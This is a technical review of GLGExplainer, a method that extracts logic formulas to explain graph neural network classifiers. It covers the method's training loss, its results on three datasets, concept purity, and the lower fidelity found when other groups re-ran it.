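For each class, the layer measures the importance $\gamma_j$ of concept $j$ by adding up the absolute values of the weights that leave it. A softmax with temperature $\tau$ makes the concepts compete:

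$$\alpha_j = \frac{e^{\gamma_j/\tau}}{\sum_l e^{\gamma_l/\tau}}, \qquad \tilde{\alpha}_j = \frac{\alpha_j}{\max_u \alpha_u}$$

The layer multiplies each concept by its $\tilde{\alpha}_j$. Concepts with $\tilde{\alpha}_j$ below 0.5 do not enter the formula. With importances of 3, 1 and 0.5 and $\tau = 1$, the rescaled values are 1, 0.14 and 0.08, so only the first concept enters the formula. With $\tau = 5$ they are 1, 0.67 and 0.61, so all three do. The training loss also includes the entropy of the $\alpha_j$, which is lowest when a single concept has all the importance.

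Barbiero and colleagues then run the network on a dataset and record which concepts were present in each example and what the network's output was. They call the result an "empirical" truth table, because rows can repeat and combinations that never occur in the data are missing. Each row with a positive output becomes a clause that joins the concepts with "and", with "not" in front of the absent ones. Joining the clauses with "or" gives the formula for the class, which standard methods can then shorten. For example, (person ∧ nose) ∨ (¬person ∧ nose) reduces to "nose".

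This works well when the concepts are given. On a task of sorting handwritten digits into odd and even, the extracted formula correctly defined an odd digit as a one, three, five, seven or nine. The formulas matched the network's predictions in 79 per cent of cases on intensive-care records and in 91 to nearly 100 per cent on the other three tasks.

In GLGExplainer, by contrast, the concepts have no known meaning in advance, and the logic network imitates the GNN instead of explaining its own predictions. The formula can therefore differ from the GNN because the logic network fails to match the GNN or because the formula fails to match the logic network. Azzolin and colleagues also switched off the entropy term and the competition between concepts, because their rounding step already yields simple inputs. They mainly kept the procedure for reading a formula off a truth table.

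### Reading a formula off a truth table

Suppose the two concepts are $N$ (nitro) and $O$ (other), and 100 molecules give these rows:

| $N$ | $O$ | Molecules | GNN answers "mutagenic" | Logic network's answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 40 | 36 | mutagenic |
| 1 | 1 | 20 | 17 | mutagenic |
| 0 | 1 | 40 | 12 | non-mutagenic |

The two rows with the answer "mutagenic" give

$$(N \land \lnot O) \lor (N \land O) = N$$

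and the remaining row gives $\lnot N \land O$ for "non-mutagenic". There is no row without any concept, because every local explanation receives one, so neither formula covers a molecule for which the local explainer returned nothing.

The formula agrees with the GNN on 36 + 17 + 28 = 81 molecules, a fidelity of 0.81. No other formula over these two concepts could do better, because any such formula must assign the same class to all molecules in a row, and this one already assigns the class that the GNN predicts for most of them. The 19 disagreements come from differences between molecules that the concept vector does not record.

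The counts are invented, but the formula is the one Azzolin and colleagues obtained for Mutagenicity. After obtaining it, they replace each abstract concept with a concrete subgraph, a step called grounding. For each prototype, they look at the local explanation with the highest assignment to it and a few random members of its cluster, and name the concept accordingly.

### The training loss

The embedder, the prototypes and the logic network train together on a loss with three parts:

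$$L = L_{\text{surr}} + \lambda_1 L_{R1} + \lambda_2 L_{R2}$$

The surrogate loss $L_{\text{surr}}$ compares the logic network's probability $p$ for class 1 with the GNN's answer $y$, which is 0 or 1:

$$L_{\text{surr}} = -y(1-p)^{\gamma}\log p - (1-y)\,p^{\gamma}\log(1-p)$$

This is the focal loss, which gives extra weight to hard cases. Its $\gamma$, set to 2 here, is unrelated to the concept importances above. If the GNN's answer is class 1, the loss is 0.001 for a predicted probability of 0.9 and 0.59 for a probability of 0.3, about 560 times as much. With the ordinary logarithmic loss, the ratio would be 11. Azzolin and colleagues reported in a December 2022 extended abstract that the focal loss made training faster but did not change the final scores much.

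The other two parts keep the prototypes and the local explanations close together. With $D$ as the set of all local explanations $g$,

$$L_{R1} = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{j=1}^{m}\min_{g \in D}\|p_j - h(g)\|^2, \qquad L_{R2} = \frac{1}{|D|}\sum_{g \in D}\min_{j}\|p_j - h(g)\|^2$$

$L_{R1}$ penalizes prototypes that have no local explanation nearby, and $L_{R2}$ penalizes local explanations that are far from every prototype. Their coefficients are 0.09 and 0.00099, so $L_{R2}$ has about one ninetieth the weight of $L_{R1}$.

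None of the three parts compares the subgraphs themselves, so two different motifs can share a concept if that helps predict the GNN's output. This happened on BAMultiShapes, where one of the six concepts collected local explanations that contained two or more motifs, in any combination. Such explanations occurred only in class 1, so telling them apart would not have improved the logic network's predictions.

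### Results on three datasets

The hospital data come from *Estimating Potential Infection Transmission Routes in Hospital Wards Using Wearable Proximity Sensors* (Vanhems, Barrat and colleagues, 2013). Patients and staff in a geriatric ward in Lyon wore radio tags that registered face-to-face contacts over four days in December 2010. Azzolin and colleagues divided the record into five-minute snapshots. For every doctor and nurse in a snapshot, they extracted the network of people within three contacts of that person. Each node is labelled with a role (doctor, nurse, patient or administrator), except the central person's, which the GNN has to predict. They obtained 880 graphs for doctors and 2,009 for nurses, then reduced these to a balanced set of 1,760.

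The scores are means over five training runs of GLGExplainer, with standard deviations of at most 0.03:

| Dataset | Concepts | Fidelity, test | Accuracy, test | Fidelity, training | Accuracy, training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BAMultiShapes | 6 | 0.96 | 0.96 | 0.96 | 0.92 |
| Mutagenicity | 2 | 0.81 | 0.79 | 0.82 | 0.78 |
| Hospital contacts | 4 | 0.85 | 0.85 | 0.89 | 0.86 |

Later tests by other groups gave lower scores, and in the node-classification experiments of *GnnXemplar* (2025) GLGExplainer often produced no formula at all.

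All the figures in the table are concept-space fidelity, which the authors computed on concept vectors without testing whether the subgraph drawn for the reader occurs in each graph. Applying the formula to a new molecule requires running the GNN, PGExplainer and the embedder first to determine which concepts are present. The formula is thus the last stage of a computation that includes the model it is meant to explain.

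The formulas for Mutagenicity in effect classify a molecule as mutagenic if it contains a nitro concept and as non-mutagenic otherwise. Azzolin and colleagues count this as a success because the nitro group is a well-known cue for mutagenicity. But they had set PGExplainer's threshold to recover the known motifs, so the result is less independent than it looks. A nitro-only rule also leaves nearly a fifth of the GNN's predictions unexplained.

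On the hospital data, the formulas contain no "and". One class corresponds to any of three concepts and the other to the fourth. This seems to result from how the data were prepared. Every local explanation that did not include the person at the centre was removed, and only one connected component can include that person. Each graph therefore has at most one local explanation and one concept, so this dataset cannot test whether the method finds logical combinations. GLGExplainer sorts the graphs into four clusters and assigns a class to each. The clusters match the expectation that nurses mostly meet nurses and patients, while doctors more often meet other doctors.

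BAMultiShapes is the only one of the three that puts this to a serious test. In one run with a fidelity of 0.98, the raw formulas were

$$\text{Class 0}: \; P_0 \lor P_1 \lor P_3 \lor P_4 \lor P_5$$

$$\begin{aligned}\text{Class 1}: \; & P_2 \lor (P_1 \land P_3) \lor (P_1 \land P_4) \lor (P_1 \land P_5) \lor (P_3 \land P_4) \\ & \lor (P_4 \land P_5) \lor (P_1 \land P_2) \lor (P_2 \land P_3) \lor (P_2 \land P_4)\end{aligned}$$

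The formulas omit negated concepts for readability, so $P_1$ in the first formula means "$P_1$ and nothing else". Read this way, one concept alone gives class 0 and two together give class 1, which is close to the rule that generated the data. $P_2$ is the mixed concept. Among $P_1$, $P_3$, $P_4$ and $P_5$, the only missing pair is $P_3$ with $P_5$, which would make sense if both stand for the same motif.

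Six concepts allow 63 combinations with at least one concept present, and the two formulas cover 14 of them, leaving 49 without an answer. These 49 are rare or absent in the data, so the gap barely affects the test scores, but it limits what we can learn from the formulas about unfamiliar graphs.

### Concept purity and the number of prototypes

A formula is only readable if each concept stands for one kind of subgraph. Concept purity measures this by labelling every local explanation and computing, for each cluster $C_i$,

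$$\text{purity}(C_i) = \frac{\text{number of members with the most frequent label}}{|C_i|}$$

A mixed cluster with eight house-and-grid subgraphs, seven house-and-wheel and five wheel-and-grid has a purity of 8/20 = 0.4. Together with five pure clusters, it would give a mean purity of 0.90 and a standard deviation of 0.22. The reported mean and standard deviation for BAMultiShapes are 0.87 and 0.24, so one or two poor clusters could explain the whole shortfall from 1. The hospital clusters have a mean purity of 0.78, based on labels that list the roles of the people involved.

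On Mutagenicity the purity is 1.00, but there are only two labels, "NO2" and "Others", and any fragment without a nitro group counts as "Others". The extended abstract by Azzolin and colleagues shows random examples from the "Others" cluster, and only some of them contain sulphur. The perfect score therefore means only that the embedder separated nitro groups from everything else, and the second concept need not have a single chemical meaning.

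Purity also guided the choice of the number of prototypes. Azzolin and colleagues took the smallest number with satisfactory fidelity and purity on validation data:

| Prototypes | BAMultiShapes, fidelity | BAMultiShapes, purity | Mutagenicity, fidelity | Mutagenicity, purity | Hospital contacts, fidelity | Hospital contacts, purity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.93 | 0.42 | 0.83 | 0.97 | 0.88 | 0.45 |
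| 4 | 0.93 | 0.73 | 0.83 | 0.99 | 0.89 | 0.80 |
| 6 | 0.95 | 0.84 | 0.84 | 0.96 | 0.89 | 0.77 |
| 8 | 0.95 | 0.91 | 0.79 | 0.99 | 0.88 | 0.70 |

Fidelity hardly depends on the number of prototypes. With only two, the formula for BAMultiShapes still agrees with the GNN on 93 per cent of graphs, although two prototypes cannot represent three motifs separately and their purity is only 0.42. Presumably the embedder learns to sort subgraphs by the class they tend to come from, since this lowers the surrogate loss. A formula over such concepts would amount to little more than "class 1 if the graph contains something typical of class 1". Because fidelity can be high even when the concepts explain almost nothing, purity is needed to rule this case out. But measuring purity requires motif labels, which nobody has for a model whose reasoning is still unknown.

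On Mutagenicity, fidelity was slightly lower with eight prototypes than with two, which suggests that something other than the number of concepts limited it. Either training failed to use the extra prototypes, or the local explanations had already lost the information needed to predict the remaining answers.

### Why discretisation matters

Without the rounding step, the logic network still imitated the GNN well, but the fidelity of the extracted formula fell to less than half. For example, one subgraph might have the concept weights (0.90, 0.10) and another (0.55, 0.45). The truth table records both as "first concept present, second absent". A network that receives the unrounded weights can classify the first as mutagenic and the second as non-mutagenic, which no formula over the two concepts can reproduce. Rounding turns both vectors into (1, 0), so the network has to classify both subgraphs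 the same way.

Azzolin and colleagues offer much the same explanation, conjecturing that rounding makes the network ignore a subgraph's exact position between the prototypes. They also tried a penalty that pushes the weights towards 0 and 1 without rounding them, but it worked less well. In effect, discretisation closes the gap between the formula and the logic network by removing information that the formula cannot express, but it leaves the gap between the logic network and the GNN.

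### The graphs with three motifs

The best evidence that GLGExplainer describes the model comes from a mistake. Under the rule for BAMultiShapes, graphs with all three motifs belong to class 0. The GNN had not learned this. Broken down by motif, its accuracy on the training graphs was:

| Motifs | True class | GNN accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 1.00 |
| House | 0 | 1.00 |
| Grid | 0 | 0.85 |
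| Wheel | 0 | 1.00 |
| All three | 0 | 0.00 |
| House and grid | 1 | 1.00 |
| House and wheel | 1 | 0.98 |
| Grid and wheel | 1 | 1.00 |

The GNN assigned every graph with three motifs to class 1, as if the rule were "at least two motifs". It classified 94 per cent of the training set correctly, so these graphs make up at most 6 per cent of that set. The test set contains none of them, so the test accuracy of 99 per cent does not reflect this error.

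The formula contained the same mistake. In the readable version, the clause with all three motifs appears under class 1, which Azzolin and colleagues say is the only difference from the true rule. A method that had only rediscovered how the dataset was built would have put the clause under class 0. On this basis, Azzolin and colleagues call GLGExplainer "a promising diagnostic tool for learned GNNs".

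The raw formulas weaken the finding somewhat. None of their clauses joins three concepts, so the three-motif case can only come from the mixed concept $P_2$, which the readable version replaces with the shapes it contains. If PGExplainer returns a graph's three motifs as separate subgraphs, each with its own concept, neither raw formula applies. The readable clause is therefore broader than the formula it came from. The formula also leaves out the GNN's other weakness, which is that it assigned 15 per cent of grid-only graphs to class 1.

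The GNN probably missed the three-motif rule because it had few examples and because "at least two motifs" is simpler than "exactly two". A logic network trained on the true labels might have made the same mistake for the same reasons. Training GLGExplainer once on the GNN's answers and once on the labels would show whether the clause moves to the other class's formula, but Azzolin and colleagues do not report this comparison. The finding still counts for more than a fidelity score, because it concerns a specific error that they could check against the GNN.

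In their extended abstract, Azzolin and colleagues made a similar argument from much weaker evidence. Before extracting local explanations, they discarded all graphs that the GNN had misclassified, and they reported a fidelity of 0.99 on BAMultiShapes. The GNN had misclassified every graph with three motifs, so GLGExplainer received none of them and the formula for class 0 could not include them. Azzolin and colleagues took the absence of these graphs as a sign that the formula explained the GNN and not just the dataset. The conference paper keeps the misclassified graphs, so its version of the finding is informative.

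A later method, TreeX, gave the opposite result on the same dataset. *Model-Level GNN Explanations via Rule-to-Graph Readout for Logit Reconstruction* (2025) reports that TreeX's rules place graphs with all three motifs in class 0, as the dataset does. The two results are compatible if the GNN that TreeX explained had learned this exception. If it had not, TreeX's rules would match the dataset but misdescribe the GNN.

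### Does the formula follow the model or the labels?

Azzolin and colleagues also argue more generally that GLGExplainer captures the behaviour of the GNN and does not bypass it. On the training graphs, fidelity is higher than accuracy for all three datasets, so the formulas match the GNN's answers more often than they match the true labels.

With two classes, it is easy to work out what this comparison measures. Let $w$ be the share of graphs that the GNN gets wrong, and $q$ the share of those errors that the formula repeats. Where the GNN is right, agreeing with it and agreeing with the label are the same thing. Where it is wrong, the formula agrees with one or the other. Hence

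$$\text{fidelity} - \text{accuracy} = wq - w(1-q) = w(2q - 1)$$

Fidelity exceeds accuracy exactly when the formula repeats more than half of the GNN's errors. The published averages give rough values for $q$:

| Dataset | Graphs | GNN errors ($w$) | Fidelity minus accuracy | Errors repeated ($q$) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BAMultiShapes | training | 0.06 | 0.04 | 0.83 |
| Mutagenicity | training | 0.13 | 0.04 | 0.65 |
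| Hospital contacts | training | 0.08 | 0.03 | 0.69 |
| Mutagenicity | test | 0.14 | 0.02 | 0.57 |
| Hospital contacts | test | 0.14 | 0.00 | 0.50 |

The GNN gets only 1 per cent of the BAMultiShapes test graphs wrong, too few to show whether the formula repeats its errors. On the other two datasets, most of the effect disappears outside the training data. For the hospital contacts, the formula repeats about half of the GNN's errors on test graphs, no more than guessing would.

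Even a high $q$ does not show that the formula follows the model. Suppose the GNN wrongly classifies a harmless molecule with a nitro group as mutagenic. A nitro rule learned from the labels alone would make the same error. Two classifiers that rely on the same obvious cue fail on many of the same graphs. Here too, the missing control is a formula trained on the labels. The comparison would support the paper's conclusion only if that formula repeated clearly fewer of the GNN's errors than GLGExplainer's formula does.

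Fidelity and accuracy may have been measured on different things. The conference paper's main text defines fidelity as the agreement between the formulas and the GNN, but its appendix defines it as the agreement between the logic network and the GNN. A 2023 workshop version by Azzolin and colleagues uses the second definition and reports identical numbers. Accuracy is always measured on the formulas, and a graph counts as an error if no clause applies to it or if clauses for different classes do. If the published fidelity was measured on the logic network, these errors lower only the accuracy and widen the gap between the two scores. The effect is probably small, since with discretisation the formulas did about as well as the logic network, but the gaps in question are only three or four points.

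### Dependence on the local explanations

Azzolin and colleagues state the main limitation, which is that fidelity depends on the quality of the local explanations. If the subgraphs for the two classes look alike, their concept vectors will too, and the logic network cannot reproduce the GNN's answers. They suggest that the formula's fidelity might therefore serve as a proxy for the quality of the local explanations, which is hard to measure.

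An experiment in the extended abstract by Azzolin and colleagues shows a problem with this idea. They added a third class to BAMultiShapes, made up of graphs with a house and a ring of six nodes. PGExplainer's output was at first "of very low quality", and they had to double its hidden units from 64 to 128. GLGExplainer then reached a fidelity of 0.97 with eight prototypes. One of the eight concepts contained about 20 local explanations that showed only the outer border of a grid, and in the formula this concept alone was sufficient for class 1.

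A graph whose only motif is a grid belongs to class 0. The GLGExplainer paper traces the clause to PGExplainer, which marked only the border of the grid in some class 1 graphs and ignored the second motif. It rarely did so in other classes. The grid-border concept therefore predicted class 1 because of how PGExplainer behaved on that class, whether or not the GNN treated grid borders as evidence for it.

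Twenty subgraphs are too few to explain a fidelity of 0.97, but a clause like this can lower the surrogate loss as much as a correct one. PGExplainer computes its edge weights from the GNN's own node vectors, so the form of a local explanation can carry information about the GNN's answer even when the explanation omits the motif responsible. Low fidelity may therefore be a reason to distrust the local explanations, although poor clustering could also cause it. High fidelity is weaker evidence in their favour, because consistent mistakes by the local explainer can raise it.

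## What happened when others re-ran GLGExplainer

GLGExplainer's published scores come from three GNNs, each with one set of local explanations. Two groups have since run the method on GNNs they trained themselves, with new local explanations from PGExplainer, and both got much lower fidelity. Armgaan and colleagues used GLGExplainer as the baseline for GraphTrail, which builds its rules from computation trees. In *LogicXGNN*, Geng, Zhao and colleagues (2026) compared it with their own rule-based method and added a stricter score, which tests whether the subgraphs shown to the reader occur in each graph.

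### Fidelity on newly trained models

Armgaan and colleagues ran the original GLGExplainer code with its recommended settings and took PGExplainer from the PyTorch Geometric library. They used three common types of GNN (GCN, GIN and GAT), which differ in how a node combines its neighbours' messages. Geng and colleagues used the official code for both GLGExplainer and PGExplainer, mostly on GCNs, the type that Azzolin and colleagues had explained. Both groups averaged their results over three random seeds.

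| Dataset | Run by | GNN | GNN's test accuracy | GLGExplainer's fidelity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BAMultiShapes | Azzolin and colleagues | GCN | 0.99 | 0.96 |
| BAMultiShapes | Armgaan and colleagues | GIN (default) | 0.94 | 0.48 |
| BAMultiShapes | Armgaan and colleagues | GCN | 0.83 | 0.49 |
| BAMultiShapes | Armgaan and colleagues | GAT | 0.50 | 0.93 |
| BAMultiShapes | Geng and colleagues | GCN | 0.805 | 0.575 |
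| Mutagenicity | Azzolin and colleagues | GCN | 0.86 | 0.81 |
| Mutagenicity | Armgaan and colleagues | GAT (default) | 0.77 | 0.62 |
| Mutagenicity | Armgaan and colleagues | GCN | 0.79 | 0.63 |
| Mutagenicity | Armgaan and colleagues | GIN | 0.79 | 0.64 |
| Mutagenicity | Geng and colleagues | GCN | 0.787 | 0.622 |

A fidelity of 0.48 on BAMultiShapes is no better than guessing. The two classes are about equally common, so a formula that always predicted the same class would match roughly half of a good GNN's predictions. On Mutagenicity, 55 per cent of the molecules are mutagenic. If the GNN's predictions split the same way, a fidelity of 0.62 is seven points better than always predicting "mutagenic". The formulas that Armgaan and colleagues obtained scored 0.55 against the true labels, the same as always predicting "mutagenic".

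The one high score in the re-runs, 0.93, was for a GAT whose accuracy was 0.50 on two equal classes, no better than chance. The GAT probably gives almost every graph the same answer, and a formula can match those answers without containing any meaningful motif. Geng and colleagues found the same failure in their own GAT, and their rules matched its predictions on 100 per cent of the graphs.

Armgaan and colleagues also tested GLGExplainer on two molecule datasets absent from the original paper. It scored 0.74 on MUTAG and 0.57 on NCI1, a set of 4,110 compounds labelled by anticancer activity. The MUTAG score has a standard deviation of 0.10 across seeds, equivalent to about four molecules in a test set of 38.

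### The leakage charge

Armgaan and colleagues write that the original Mutagenicity results "might be inflated due to test data leakage". They point to code in PGExplainer's public repository that restricts the training set to molecules containing the nitro or amine groups, the motifs that PGExplainer is then supposed to find. They argue that the resulting explanations overemphasise these motifs. When they trained on all the graphs instead, the explanations became more varied and GLGExplainer's performance fell.

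The filter is a real problem, but "test data leakage" is an odd name for it, because leakage normally means that information about the test graphs has reached training. The filter as described removes training graphs and introduces a chemist's opinion of the right answer. The cutoff for edge weights, which Armgaan and colleagues do not mention, is a better candidate for leakage, since Azzolin and colleagues tuned it on all the molecules, presumably including the test set.

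The filter probably affected the original results. For BAMultiShapes and the hospital contacts, Azzolin and colleagues extracted their own local explanations, training PGExplainer on the training split. For Mutagenicity, they replicated the local explanations of the PGExplainer paper, as they had for their extended abstract, so they probably used its filter too. How much the filter raised the score is unknown, because Armgaan and colleagues don't report results with and without it on the same GNN, and their GNNs differ from the original one in other ways. A filter on nitro and amine groups also can't explain the drop on BAMultiShapes, which is more than twice as large as the drop on Mutagenicity.

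For the other datasets, Armgaan and colleagues complain that the original work supplies local explanations without making clear which PGExplainer settings produced them. They tried the recommended settings and then tuned extensively, but could not reproduce the explanations, and the original authors did not answer their email. The complaint about settings is only partly fair, because the appendix by Azzolin and colleagues lists those for BAMultiShapes: five training epochs, a learning rate of 0.007, a small penalty on explanation size and none on intermediate edge weights. But PGExplainer computes its edge weights from the GNN's node vectors, so settings that worked for one GNN may fail on another.

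### Mixed clusters and empty ones

Armgaan and colleagues also drew random local explanations from each cluster, for several seeds and all four of their datasets, and compared them by eye. In one MUTAG run, the five subgraphs drawn for class 0 were of four different types. In another, three subgraphs looked alike across the two classes. On BAMultiShapes, the concepts looked nothing like houses, grids or wheels, and two prototypes had no local explanations.

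This does not necessarily contradict the concept purity of 1.00 that Azzolin and colleagues reported for Mutagenicity, because even a very mixed "Others" cluster would count as pure under their two-label scheme. Armgaan and colleagues provide pictures but no purity scores, so it is hard to say how much worse their clusters were than the originals.

The empty prototypes are more surprising, because the training loss penalises prototypes that have no local explanation nearby. A prototype can still end up empty because the penalty depends only on its distance to the closest local explanation, even if another prototype is closer to that explanation. If a subgraph is at a squared distance of 0.2 from prototype A and 0.1 from prototype B, A incurs almost no penalty, but the subgraph is assigned to B.

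### Testing for the subgraphs themselves

A mixed cluster does little harm to concept-space fidelity as long as membership in it predicts the GNN's output. It becomes a problem when someone reads the formula, because the reader sees one subgraph per concept. Armgaan and colleagues tested this with a variant they call GLGExplainer-iso, which replaces each concept with the subgraph closest to it in the embedding space and counts the concept as present in a graph only if the graph contains that subgraph.

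Geng and colleagues turned the same idea into a general metric, data-grounded fidelity. Every class has a rule, and each rule is either true or false of a given graph. With two classes there are four possible outcomes:

| Rule for class 0 | Rule for class 1 | Prediction |
|---|---|---|
| true | false | class 0 |
| false | true | class 1 |
| false | false | none, counts as wrong |
| true | true | none, counts as wrong |

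Let $y(G)$ be the GNN's answer for graph $G$ and $\hat{y}(G)$ the prediction of the rules, which exists only if exactly one rule is true. Data-grounded fidelity over the test graphs is

$$\text{Fid}_D = \frac{\sum_{G} w_{y(G)} \cdot \mathbb{1}[\hat{y}(G) = y(G)]}{\sum_{G} w_{y(G)}}$$

where $\mathbb{1}[\cdot]$ is 1 if the condition holds and 0 otherwise, and $w_c$ is a weight for class $c$ that keeps a rare class from being swamped by a common one. Suppose the GNN puts 80 graphs in class 0 and 20 in class 1, and the rules match it on 72 and 10 of them. Without weights the score is 82/100 = 0.82. With weights of 1/80 and 1/20, it is the average of 0.9 and 0.5, or 0.70. Geng and colleagues don't give the values of their weights, but weights of this kind would explain why GraphTrail scores exactly 50 per cent on one dataset, where its rule always gives the same class.

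Azzolin and colleagues had already counted ambiguous answers as wrong in their accuracy scores, but on concept vectors.

Here are both groups' results for GLGExplainer:

| Dataset | Armgaan and colleagues, concept space | Armgaan and colleagues, subgraphs | Geng and colleagues, concept space | Geng and colleagues, data-grounded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BAMultiShapes | 0.48 | 0.00 | 0.575 | 0.311 |
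| Mutagenicity | 0.62 | 0.53 | 0.622 | 0.390 |
| NCI1 | 0.57 | 0.49 | 0.581 | 0.096 |
| MUTAG | 0.74 | 0.61 | not tested | not tested |
| IMDB | not tested | not tested | 0.535 | 0.000 |
| BBBP | not tested | not tested | 0.525 | no rules learned |

IMDB contains 1,000 networks of actors who appeared together in films, and BBBP contains 2,050 molecules labelled by whether they can cross from the blood into the brain.

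Fidelity fell in every case where there was a rule to test, but the two groups found very different losses. Their concept-space scores for NCI1 are almost the same, yet switching to subgraphs lowered fidelity by eight points in one group's experiments and 48 in the other's. On BAMultiShapes it was Armgaan and colleagues who found the larger loss. The grounded scores evidently depend on which subgraph represents each concept, and perhaps on details of the matching. They can also vary between runs of the same experiment, as with the NCI1 score of 0.096, which has a standard deviation of 0.078.

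The BBBP row is also odd because it gives a concept-space fidelity of 0.525 for a method that learned no rules. Geng and colleagues may have followed the appendix of the original paper and measured fidelity on the logic network, which makes predictions even when no formula can be extracted from it. If so, the gap between their two columns includes any loss between the network and the formula, as well as the loss from replacing concepts with subgraphs. Class weights may also contribute to the gap if only the data-grounded score uses them. Armgaan and colleagues define fidelity on the formula itself, so their two columns better isolate the fidelity lost through grounding.

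### A molecule that satisfies both rules

Geng and colleagues found that GLGExplainer's rules for Mutagenicity can conflict. In one set of rules, a subgraph assigned to one class was itself part of a subgraph assigned to the other. The effect is easiest to see with invented subgraphs. Suppose the rules are

- mutagenic: the molecule contains two bonded carbons, one of which carries a nitro group (C–C–NO2);
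- non-mutagenic: the molecule contains two bonded carbons, one of which carries a nitrogen (C–C–N).

Nitrobenzene is a ring of six carbons with a nitro group attached. It contains the larger subgraph and therefore also the smaller one. Both rules are true, so the prediction counts as wrong whatever the GNN answered. Two relatives of nitrobenzene show the other outcomes:

| Molecule | C–C–NO2 | C–C–N | Prediction |
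|---|---|---|---|
| Nitrobenzene (ring with a nitro group) | yes | yes | none, both rules true |
| Aniline (ring with an amine group) | no | yes | non-mutagenic |
| Benzene (plain ring) | no | no | none, neither rule true |

These rules cannot classify any molecule as mutagenic, because every molecule that contains the larger subgraph also contains the smaller one. This problem does not arise in concept space. If PGExplainer marks only the nitro group and its two carbons in nitrobenzene, the embedder assigns this subgraph to a single concept and the formula classifies the molecule as mutagenic. This counts as a match if the GNN predicts the same class.

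Geng and colleagues computed the share of each class for which the rules give the right answer using only subgraphs that occur in real molecules. All of GLGExplainer's subgraphs on Mutagenicity met that condition, so none were excluded. The share was 75 per cent for non-mutagenic molecules and 6 per cent for mutagenic ones. The average data-grounded fidelity of 0.39 does not show how rarely the rules identify mutagens, the class a chemist would most want explained.

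However, part of the conflict may come from how the rules were read. GLGExplainer's formulas are printed without their negated concepts. In full, the second rule would be "C–C–N and not C–C–NO2", which is false for nitrobenzene, so only the first rule would apply. Geng and colleagues treat the overlap between the two subgraphs as enough to make both rules true, which suggests they tested the shortened version. If so, restoring the negations would remove some double matches and might raise the score considerably. It would not help with molecules like benzene that match neither rule.

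### What a score near zero means

With two classes, a rule that always names one of them cannot easily score 0.00, because it would have to be wrong on every graph, and reversing its answers would then give a perfect predictor. The zeros on BAMultiShapes and IMDB almost certainly mean that every test graph matched either no rule or both. Geng and colleagues cite IMDB as an example of explanations that match no real graph. That can't be literally true for GLGExplainer, because its subgraphs are taken from real graphs, though they may be absent from all the test graphs. But IMDB's nodes have no features and its networks are dense, so a small subgraph such as a triangle would occur in nearly every network, and two such subgraphs would make both rules match nearly every network.

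Data-grounded fidelity gives the same score to a subgraph that is too specific and never matches as to one that is too general and always matches. Precision helps a little to tell an ambiguous rule from a wrong one, because it is calculated only over the graphs that got a definite answer. On NCI1, GLGExplainer's precision against the GNN's answers was 68 per cent. Dividing the fidelity of 0.096 by 0.68 gives 0.14, so only about one graph in seven got a definite answer, and most of those answers agreed with the GNN. On Mutagenicity, the precision was 71 per cent, and the same calculation suggests that about 55 per cent of graphs got a definite answer. Both shares are rough estimates, since the published precision is an average over the two classes.

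Exact matching is also a strict test of a concept, because the picture shows only one member of its cluster. If the picture has a nitro group attached to a carbon, a molecule with a nitro group attached to a nitrogen fails the test, though the GNN may treat the two alike and the embedder may put them in the same cluster. A chemist would probably see the resemblance, but the formula doesn't specify how much resemblance is enough, so somebody has to decide. Geng and colleagues trace the problem to GLGExplainer forming its clusters before it picks the examples to display, so that even a badly mixed cluster yields a tidy picture.

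### Notes from the reproduction

Geng and colleagues had more contact with the original authors than Armgaan and colleagues did, and they list three difficulties.

The public code relies on local explanations computed in advance and doesn't include the code that generates them, so it can't run on a new dataset as it stands. Azzolin and colleagues had written that their code covered the extraction of local explanations, but they may have meant only the step that cuts PGExplainer's weighted graphs into subgraphs. On the advice of Azzolin and colleagues, Geng and colleagues added the official PGExplainer code and tuned it themselves.

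The results of both PGExplainer and GLGExplainer depended heavily on settings and random seeds. Geng and colleagues report that the original authors confirmed they had trouble reproducing their own results consistently and blamed "high stochasticity" in training. This is a second-hand account of a private exchange, and it seems at odds with the published standard deviations of at most 0.03. Both can be right if the five published runs used the same GNN and local explanations and varied only the last stage. In the re-run, the seed also changed the GNN.

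Geng and colleagues computed a stability score by dividing the number of subgraphs that appeared in all three runs by the largest number found in any one run. GLGExplainer scored 40 per cent on Mutagenicity. But each run used a differently trained GNN, and if those GNNs work differently, a good explainer should give different explanations for them. Even LogicXGNN, which has no randomness of its own, scored only 67 per cent. GraphTrail scored 37.5 per cent, so GLGExplainer is not unusually unstable compared with its rivals.

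The last difficulty is that GLGExplainer needs outside knowledge to turn local explanations into concepts. Geng and colleagues used concepts that LogicXGNN had learned, but they don't explain how. Their baseline therefore relied partly on the method it was being compared with, and it is unclear whether this helped or hurt the baseline.

Speed was a smaller issue. GLGExplainer took about 12 minutes on Mutagenicity but did not finish within 12 hours on any of three large collections of social networks. This is because PGExplainer has to process every graph, and even the smallest collection has 12,725.

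### How much of the drop is GLGExplainer's fault?

Researchers with a competing method to promote did both re-runs, and the comparisons are not quite even. Geng and colleagues report their own best result across several rule sizes but ran GLGExplainer with default settings. In the data-grounded test, a LogicXGNN concept can match through a learned rule that covers many subgraphs, while a GLGExplainer concept must match through a single picture. GraphTrail gives a rule for only one class, so it cannot produce a double match.

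The explained models differ too. The original GNN for BAMultiShapes had a test accuracy of 0.99, while the one Geng and colleagues trained had 0.805. A GNN that is wrong on about a fifth of the graphs may be using cues other than the three motifs, and a formula about houses, grids and wheels would then describe it badly. Lower accuracy can't fully explain the low fidelity, since Armgaan and colleagues' GIN had an accuracy of 0.94 and GLGExplainer's fidelity was still 0.48. On Mutagenicity, the GNNs in the re-runs were seven to nine points less accurate than the original, while fidelity was 17 to 19 points lower.

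Geng and colleagues nevertheless call their results "largely consistent" with the original paper, and write that their concept-space scores align closely with both the original scores and those of Armgaan and colleagues. Their scores of 0.622 for Mutagenicity and 0.581 for NCI1 are within about a point of what Armgaan and colleagues found, but their scores are far below the original ones. The original paper reported 0.81 for Mutagenicity and 0.96 for BAMultiShapes, where Geng and colleagues got 0.575. The 38-point drop on BAMultiShapes is a failure to replicate, whatever the cause.

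The agreement between the two re-runs is the strongest evidence against the method. The groups trained different GNNs and used different versions of PGExplainer, and neither had a reason to favor the other's results (Geng and colleagues are as critical of GraphTrail as of GLGExplainer). Both re-runs, however, used local explanations that were not tuned as well as the original's. This suggests that PGExplainer was the main source of the drop, which fits the warning by Azzolin and colleagues that fidelity depends on the quality of the local explanations.

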